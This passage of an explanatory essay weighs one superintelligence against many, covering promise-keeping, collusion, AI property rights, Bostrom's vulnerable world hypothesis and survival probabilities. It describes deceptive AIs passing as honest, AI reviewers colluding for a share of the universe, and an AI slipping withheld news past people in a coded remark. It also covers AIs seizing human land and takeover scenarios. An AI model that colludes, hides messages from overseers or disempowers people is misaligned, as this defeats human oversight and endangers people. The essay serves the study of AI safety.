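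It also assumes that people can't tell which AIs will keep their promises. Suppose people control whether an AI is released, and it promises them a share *s* of everything it later acquires. They release it with probability *h* if it will keep this promise and with probability *c* if it won't. The AI's expected share is *h*(1 − *s*) if it is honest and *c* if it isn't, so it does better by being honest only if *c* is below *h*(1 − *s*). If people ask for half and release honest AIs 80% of the time, they have to release dishonest ones less than 40% of the time. If they ask for only 1%, the limit rises to 79.2%.

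People with modest demands would therefore not need to be very good inspectors. But they would need to do better than chance, and a deceptive superintelligence could offer all the same evidence as an honest one. Anyone able to tell the two apart might also know enough to build an AI that wanted to help people in the first place. AIs would also have trouble relying on human promises, since a government that promised not to switch an AI off could lose an election, and its successor might break the promise.

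Finally, people might be unable to punish an AI for breaking an agreement. Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war only to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a much stronger party loses almost nothing by fighting. If an AI had a 99.9% chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1% of the prize by fighting, it would accept no deal that gave people more than 0.2% of the prize. Mutual restraint would also be hard to arrange, because an AI may have no cities or civilians that people could offer to spare in return for theirs.

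None of these assumptions is true yet. People own the chip factories and power stations, and they can still switch AIs off. The argument applies only once people lose that control, and even then it doesn't show that AIs must exclude them. Some of the bargains that Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows give people a generous share, but others leave them only what they could secure alone, which might be nothing. The 20 superintelligences have more to divide if people get nothing, so they might plausibly exclude people unless at least one of them cares about people or needs them.

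### Whether AIs would manage to collude

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler says he thinks people can prevent collusion by dividing large tasks among many specialised AI systems. Some systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, separate agents carry out its steps, and further systems monitor the work and report to people.

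Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely, interact repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. Drexler would reverse all these conditions by using many AI reviewers with different training and opposing objectives, which could communicate only through narrow channels. Each would make a single decision with little knowledge of its wider circumstances, and one honest report would expose the collusion.

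If each of ten reviewers has an independent 20% chance of reporting a plot, all ten stay silent only 11% of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, they stay silent 80% of the time. Most of the protection therefore comes from differences between the reviewers, and adding copies of the same model helps very little.

Drexler's proposal handles Yudkowsky's bribe better when the designer only promises to share the universe than when it hides a successor in the design. A reviewer that sees only the finished design can't inspect the designer, so it can't verify the promise. But it can inspect the successor for evidence that the promise will be kept, and narrow channels don't keep the successor out because reviewers have to read the design.

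The bribe could also be enormous. If the designer offers equal shares to itself and ten reviewers, each share is one eleventh of the universe. A reviewer that wanted such a share might prefer even a 1% chance of getting it to any reward people could offer for reporting the plot. But a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own would not want a share. Drexler denies that superhuman intelligence has to be an agent with its own goals, while Yudkowsky expects training for difficult tasks to produce one. Their disagreement about collusion depends largely on this question.

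Drexler claims that people *can* build systems that resist collusion, so an example of AIs colluding elsewhere doesn't refute him. But his claim offers little reassurance about superintelligences that already run their own affairs, since they would probably be few, deal with each other repeatedly and communicate freely. Even today's agents from a single developer have coordinated without being prompted to. Drexler's method is better suited to an earlier period, when people still assign the AIs' roles and could use untrusted AIs to help build defences against later ones.

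### Allies among the AIs

People might not need to join the AIs' agreements if some of the AIs represented them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning its goals are compatible with human interests. People would then have a 10% chance of a good outcome if one AI took over, but if many AIs survived, about a tenth of them would be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do, even if most AIs are not aligned.

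If each of 20 AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. But developers who use similar methods may make the same mistakes. If the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is still 10%.

A minority of aligned AIs could do a great deal for people if the superintelligences divided resources according to strength. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so aligned AIs with a tenth of the Sun's output could supply Earth's share more than 200 million times over. But they would need to be strong enough to get a share, and an AI that holds back to protect people may grow more slowly than its rivals.

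The comparison with small states is less reassuring. Small states have influence when larger ones compete for their votes, territory or military bases, and they lose it when the larger ones reach an agreement at their expense. Russia, Prussia and Austria, for example, divided Poland among themselves in three stages, and by 1795 no Polish state remained. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that people could become civilian casualties of a long war between AIs. A treaty between the AIs would remove that danger, but it could also end the rivalry that gave them a reason to seek human support.

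### Contracts and property

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and misaligned AIs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations can. They think a right not to be harmed needlessly, like the one some animals have, would do little for human safety. Economic rights would let humans and AIs make many small exchanges over a long period, which would give AIs a direct reason to keep the peace with people, since a war would end the trade.

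Suppose trade with people is worth 1 per round to an AI, and seizing everything they own would be worth 3 per round. If the AI values each round at 0.9 times the one before, trade is worth 10 in total and the seized property 30. The AI does better by trading if it would lose more than 20 in a war. If AIs become so productive that human trade is worth only 0.1 per round, the AI does better by trading only if it would lose more than 29. So trade gives AIs less reason for peace as they become more capable.

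#### Comparative advantage

An AI could gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything. In an online discussion of the paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib imagines an AI that wants to find prime numbers and has a limited supply of chips. It can use each chip either to search for primes or to control a robot that repairs its servers.

| One hour of work | Primes found | Or repairs done |
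|---|---|---|
| AI, using one chip | 1,000 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

Each repair the AI does itself uses chip time that could have found 100 primes, while a person gives up only one prime to do a repair. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, and both sides gain if the AI trades anything between 1 and 100 primes for each one. In return for a repair, for example, the AI could use the chip time it needs to find 50 primes to design a vaccine instead, and people might value the vaccine far more than an hour of their work.

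But the AI will never pay more than 100 primes for an hour of the person's work. If the land and energy that keep the person alive for that hour could run another chip, the AI would pay up to 1,000 primes for them, so the person couldn't earn enough to rent what they need to live. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that the theory of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Comparative advantage did not keep horses from being sent to the glue factory when cars replaced them.

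People who owned land could live on part of it and rent out the rest. They would then depend more on property than on wages, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people who own no capital would survive. Landowners would be at risk too, because the AI could avoid paying rent by taking their land. Yudkowsky notes that European settlers often gained more by taking Native Americans' land than they would have by leaving them on it and trading with them.

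Salib agrees that there are "no guarantees" and that people may be doomed if covering the Earth in solar panels is by far the cheapest source of power. If energy from space is almost as cheap, Salib thinks people could trade for a long time and become rich by today's standards while owning a tiny share of total wealth. But AIs can copy themselves, so the supply of rival workers may grow until human work is worth very little. A participant in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that AIs may not be perfect substitutes for people. People still pay to watch human chess players, even though cheap software can beat them. However, most customers for this kind of work are other people, so it may not earn anything that could be used to pay an AI for land.

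#### Whether AIs would respect human property

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* proposes extending civilisation's framework of voluntary cooperation to AIs. If each AI is a small player among many, it has an interest in upholding rules that let it trade with all the others. Taking human property might make other AIs fear losing their own.

That fear would protect people only if AIs couldn't make a rule that covered only themselves. According to *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture abstract, general rules help people cope with limited memory, bias and difficulty coordinating in large numbers. AIs without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law and, like PrudentBot, might spare only those able to retaliate.

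### Harm without a broken promise

In a 2021 essay on multipolar failure, Critch described how AIs could endanger people without conspiring against anyone. In one of its stories, AI takes over the management of one company after another. The companies trade mostly with each other and grow too complex for regulators or their own boards to follow. They gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people are sure of the danger, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

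The companies in this story could honour every contract. If one polluted another's factory, the two could negotiate a settlement, but neither would have the job of protecting the air people breathe. Replacing a single company's AI wouldn't help much, because a company that slowed down to protect people would lose business to the others.

This can happen even without misalignment, because AIs that faithfully serve separate owners can ruin something that everyone shares. If a project earns a company's owners $1 million and does $1 billion of damage spread evenly over 8 billion people, each owner's share of the damage is about 12 cents. An AI that served the owners would warn them about the damage, but they might tell it to carry on.

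### What would have to hold

Cooperation among AIs can protect people only if at least one party able to enforce the agreement wants people protected or would lose something if they were harmed. Aligned AIs could meet this condition if they were strong enough when the terms were set. People could meet it while they still controlled something that AIs needed. Trade would help for a time, but its value to AIs may fall, so people would need protection in place before then, in a form that AIs couldn't repeal later. One possibility is to make protecting people a permanent duty of whatever system enforces the AIs' own treaty.

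*Law-Following AI* proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. Such agents could protect human property without caring about its owners. But they would not stop Critch's companies unless the law also limited the total damage to air, water and land and gave someone the power to halt production. People could measure much of that damage themselves, without reading any AI's code.

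## Whether security requires a single AI

A duty to protect people does little good unless somebody can enforce it against the strongest AI in the world. A singleton could enforce it, because by definition it has no rival that can defy it. Bostrom argues that a singleton could also solve problems that may have no solution in a world of many independent powers. Rival powers waste resources on arms races even if they never fight. They may also race to colonise space and use up resources that everyone could have shared, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts. Or one group may gain a decisive technological lead and take nearly everything for itself.

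Competition can also change which kinds of AI exist. Suppose half the world's resources belong to AIs that spend everything on growth and expand by 3% a year, and the other half belong to AIs that spend some of their resources on looking after people and expand by 2% a year. After 500 years the first group owns about 130 times as much as the second, even though neither group has attacked the other. A singleton could prevent this by taxing the faster growers.

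### The vulnerable-world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

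Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion using glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from every home.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon that could destroy a city, whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people today. If the police stopped 99% of them and the rest each destroyed a city, the world would lose 80 cities. If a single success could end civilisation, as an engineered disease might, keeping the total risk to 1% would require limiting each person's chance of success to about one in 800,000.

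Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them.

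Cheap weapons are only one kind of vulnerability. A technology might also give powerful actors an incentive to strike first, or give many people an incentive to do slight harm that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. It might also carry a hidden danger that leads its inventors to destroy civilisation by accident.

Superintelligence could create any of these vulnerabilities. If only a few superintelligences exist, the obvious danger is a first strike. If anyone can run one at home, the danger is more like that of the bomb made of glass and metal. The companies in Critch's story, which use up air and water while honouring every contract, are similar to the global warming case.

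Bostrom argues that a general defence needs extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To illustrate the policing, he describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's annual output. But a state that watches its own citizens perfectly can still attack its neighbours, so some institution would also have to control states.

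It may be too late to build these powers after a black ball appears. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could start by accident, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A dangerous discovery in biology might leave only days or hours to respond.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and warns that a world government could itself become a single point of failure. Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports the case for reliable prevention rather than for a single AI. The institution Bostrom has in mind would have to prevent great-power wars and the worst arms races, but it could leave most other matters alone. A dominant superpower or a treaty organisation with real powers might be able to do this.

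A single AI wouldn't remove every vulnerability. Inventors who overlook a hidden danger go ahead because they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. Perfect coordination would not stop them, because they would all agree to proceed.

### The case for many

If a country adopts a ruinous economic system today, other countries can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can copy its more successful neighbours. Bostrom points out that none of these corrections would work on a bad singleton. Trivedi and colleagues similarly argue that if a single AI's alignment is subtly wrong, or if the world changes in ways its training did not cover, there is no backup, competitor or independent check. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, adds that an AI that took control by rapidly improving itself would have to be perfectly aligned on the first attempt.

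Having several AIs may also help find mistakes. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect groups of AI agents with different ways of thinking to make deeper discoveries than a single superintelligent agent. This variety also helps them spot danger. If each of five AIs overlooks a certain kind of danger 5% of the time, and their blind spots are independent, all five will overlook it only about once in three million times. A single AI could create some variety inside itself, and Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a range of different societies for this reason, but the AI would then be choosing its own critics.

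The Foresight Institute is more concerned about unchecked power. It regards civilisation as an existing superintelligence because it combines the abilities of many people and institutions. In the Institute's view, civilisation serves human interests because it increasingly relies on voluntary cooperation. The Institute would bring AIs into this system instead of replacing it with a ruler. One of its models is the US Constitution, which gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against one another. This made government slower but reduced the risk of tyranny.

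The comparison supports a different conclusion from the one the Institute draws. American institutions check one another inside a state with a single national army and a supreme court. When eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the federal government fought a war to keep them. The Constitution is therefore a precedent for many powers under enforced rules, but it provides little evidence of how independent powers would balance one another.

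The Institute's objection to how a singleton would be created is stronger. If a government believed that a rival was about to build an AI able to take over the world, it would have a reason to attack first, even if the belief was false. Bostrom agrees that creating a singleton by force could be very dangerous if its opponents are powerful, though trying to prevent one can be dangerous too.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether superintelligence has to be an agent that could rule. Developers could instead provide it as a range of services, including the service of developing new services. A translation system might benefit from superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Drexler expects superintelligent services to be possible before superintelligent agents. People could then use these services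 to build strong defences before they faced a superintelligent opponent, making the world hard for a later misaligned agent to attack.

This plan depends on building the defences before the agents, and it is hard to see what would make every developer wait.

Having many AIs can also cause failures. Trivedi and colleagues imagine an evening in San Francisco when three competing AIs make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner although there are empty tables. Each AI does what its designers wanted. They concede that decentralisation guarantees nothing, but they mainly criticise designing an AI as if nobody would react to it. That mistake would also cause problems for a single AI, since people and institutions would still respond to what it did.

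### Where the two sides part

Suppose again, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do, that each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. Whether ten AIs are better than one depends on how many of them have to be aligned and on whether their chances are independent.

- If one aligned AI is enough to protect people, ten independent AIs give a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.
- If one misaligned AI is enough to destroy people, all ten have to be aligned. The chance is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.
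- If the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance is 10%, the same as with one AI.

The gap between 65% and one in ten billion comes entirely from an assumption about attack and defence. Suppose every misaligned AI attacks people once, and the aligned AIs stop each attack with probability *s*. An AI then does no harm if it is aligned, which has probability 0.1, or if it is misaligned and fails, which has probability 0.9*s*. People survive if all ten do no harm and at least one is aligned to provide the defence. The chance of this is

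(0.1 + 0.9*s*)¹⁰ − (0.9*s*)¹⁰.

The second term removes the cases in which all ten are misaligned and nobody is there to stop them.

| Chance of stopping each attack (*s*) | Chance that people survive with ten AIs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65% |
| 95% | 42% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 0% | one in ten billion |

Ten AIs are therefore safer than one only if the aligned ones can stop more than 80% of attacks. If each misaligned AI attacks ten times, they have to stop nearly 98%. The formula assumes that one defender is as good as several, which is too pessimistic when many AIs are aligned. It also assumes that misaligned AIs always attack. Some might prefer to trade or might fear retaliation, in which case *s* should include the chance that an AI never attacks.

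Better alignment raises the level of defence needed for many AIs to be safer than one, because it also makes a single AI much safer. If each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, a single AI gives people a 90% chance of being safe, and ten are better only if the aligned ones can stop about 90% of attacks.

The short attack times in the lag-attack-defence model would make *s* low. So would weapons that are easy to release and hard to contain, like Bostrom's black balls. People have good reason to prefer fewer AIs if they expect such weapons, and more AIs if they expect Drexler's defences to work.

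The results differ again if the conflict is a long struggle that the larger side wins. Suppose all ten AIs are equally strong and people need at least six on their side. People's chance of winning is about one in 7,000 if each AI is 10% likely to be aligned, and 99.8% if each is 90% likely to be. The Foresight Institute quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as expecting that many AIs will stop the occasional bad one, much as good people contain bad ones. In this kind of struggle, that expectation is sound if most AIs are aligned, but if most are misaligned, adding more AIs makes the outcome worse.

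#### How independent the AIs are

The AIs may be only partly independent. Suppose each of the ten has a 10% chance of being aligned, and there is a 50% chance that they all share a single outcome and a 50% chance that they are independent. If one aligned AI is enough, people's chance of a good outcome falls from 65% under full independence to 38%. If all ten have to be aligned, it rises from one in ten billion to 5%. Having developers build their AIs differently therefore helps if defence is easier than attack, but does harm if attack is easier, because every new design is another chance to get alignment wrong.

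AIs developed separately can still join forces later. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI bad news about Microsoft and told it not to pass the news on. Asked for investment advice, it made a remark about clouds on the horizon that meant nothing to human readers, but a second AI worked out the news from it. People could use the safeguards in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* against such messages between AIs they control, but not between independent superpowers.

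### How single a single AI would be

A single superintelligence would probably run as many copies. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by the Foresight Institute, describes an AI that takes over most of the world's computers and has millions or billions of cooperating copies. Such copies might not keep cooperating.

If the AI's goal is to protect "this system", each copy may take the phrase to mean itself. Copies that learn from their work will also change in different ways, as one manages a mine and another a hospital. If they recognise one another only by identical code, as CliqueBot does, the first update that reaches only some of them will turn them into opponents. A copy at another star would also have to act on old instructions or its own judgement, because a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years.

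Suppose a single AI runs as a million copies, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of acquiring goals that conflict with those of the rest. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63%. The AI would have to inspect its copies, limit what any one copy could do alone, and shut down those that had changed. Several AIs enforcing a treaty would have to do much the same work.

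Cooperation should be easier among copies of the same AI. They start with the same goals, have less reason to hide their code, and can replace a faulty copy from a backup. But identical code is not enough to prevent conflict, as Payne found when two copies of Claude led rival countries in a simulation. Copies also share weaknesses, so an input that deceives one may deceive them all.

Many AIs bound by a treaty that none of them can break count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom also allows for a singleton that its inhabitants hardly notice, because it enforces only a few background conditions such as basic security. The Foresight Institute wants simple, fixed rules under which many different agents pursue their own goals. If no agent could break those rules, the resulting system would also be a singleton.

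Predictions also conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. Millidge thinks a world of many AIs is more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware limits how fast an AI can grow, and the leading competitors are close together. Both would be right if many AIs ended up under rules that none of them could escape.

### Three arrangements compared

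The practical choice is therefore among a single AI, many AIs under an enforced order, and a loose balance of power in which each AI relies on its own strength and its allies.

| | One AI | Enforced order with many AIs | Loose balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | One error can spread everywhere | Members can check each other's plans | Any AI can cause a disaster alone |
| **Attack** | No outside rival, but copies may rebel | Enforcers can stop an attack they detect in time | Safety depends on defence and retaliation |
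| **Tyranny** | Nobody can resist a bad ruler | A faction may capture the enforcers | No single ruler, but strong AIs may exploit the weak |
| **Reversibility** | Only if the AI allows it | Members can change the rules if the enforcers obey them | High, unless one side wins or a war destroys everyone |

#### Accident

Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of mistaking a disastrous experiment for a safe one, and the AIs' errors are independent. A single AI would go ahead with a disastrous experiment 5% of the time. In a loose balance of ten AIs, any of them can go ahead alone, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If an enforced order requires six of the ten to approve, the chance falls below one in 100,000. If each AI also has a 5% chance of mistaking a safe experiment for a disastrous one, the order would wrongly block fewer than one in 10,000 safe experiments.

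The advantage disappears if all ten make the same mistake. A single AI could also train separate internal reviewers and require most of them to agree, although it could still overrule them. The best defence of a loose balance is that some accidents are local. If one AI's power grid fails or its software is corrupted, the others can carry on and learn from the failure, but this doesn't help with an accident that destroys the planet.

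#### Attack

A single AI that controls every weapon has no outside enemy, and if it is aligned, it can provide the near-total prevention of catastrophe that a vulnerable world needs. But its rivals may attack before it gains that control.

An enforced order could arise by agreement, without that war. But its enforcers would have to detect secret preparations and respond before an attack succeeded, and current verification methods can't guarantee this between superintelligences. If any member could develop an unstoppable weapon in a hidden laboratory, the order would be no safer than a loose balance.

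Deterrence is the main hope for keeping a loose balance of power among AIs stable. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe missile submarines made the Cold War more stable from the mid-1960s, because an attacker could not expect to find and destroy them. AIs might get similar protection from hidden computers and weapons. But scholars disagree about how much luck it took to avoid a nuclear war, and a superintelligence might be much better at finding hidden forces than either superpower was.

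#### Tyranny

An AI that perfectly obeys its owners could make them tyrants. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* points out that guaranteed good behaviour from a superintelligent AI would not be enough for safety, because the people who deploy AI may be malicious or incompetent. A single AI would avoid this danger only if it served everyone and refused orders to do otherwise. If it stopped serving everyone, nobody outside it could correct it.

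A government has to be able to control the governed and also be made to control itself, a problem the Foresight Institute attributes to James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution. An enforced order faces the same problem, because enforcers strong enough to stop any member may also be able to rule all of them. Members could reduce this risk by dividing enforcement among several AIs and requiring most of them to agree before using force, but this brings back the danger of collusion and slows the response to an attack.

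A loose balance of power among AIs prevents any one of them from ruling everyone, but it gives weaker parties no rights. As the partitions of Poland showed, strong powers can keep the peace among themselves by dividing up a weaker neighbour. People would be safer under an enforced order whose rules protected them, provided that people had helped write those rules.

#### Reversibility

Bostrom warns that a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might last forever. A loose balance can turn into an enforced order or a single AI, but neither can easily turn back into a balance. This is a reason not to choose a single AI while anyone is unsure whether it is aligned.

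A counterargument is that a balance of power has to survive year after year. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if conflict among AIs is persistent enough, people might do better to accept a one-time risk with a single AI. Suppose a balance has a 1% chance each year of ending in a war that kills everyone, and that a single aligned AI would remove this risk permanently. Under the balance, people's chance of survival falls below 90% within 11 years and below 10% after about 230 years. Over a long enough period, even a single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned would be safer.

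People could also keep a balance among AIs temporarily and use the time for alignment research before moving to a single AI. If the chance that a single AI would be aligned is 10% today, waiting a year at a 1% risk of war is worthwhile if the research raises that chance above 10.1%. If the chance is already 90%, the research has to raise it above 90.9%. An enforced order would strengthen the case for waiting if it reduced the yearly risk of war.

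Such an order takes time to build, so Bostrom's warning about black balls applies to it too. AIs and governments might need inspectors, records of computer chips and agreed penalties in place before they know which weapon they have to stop. Bostrom suggests that people could prepare surveillance powers without fully using them, but admits that even powers held in reserve make oppression more likely.
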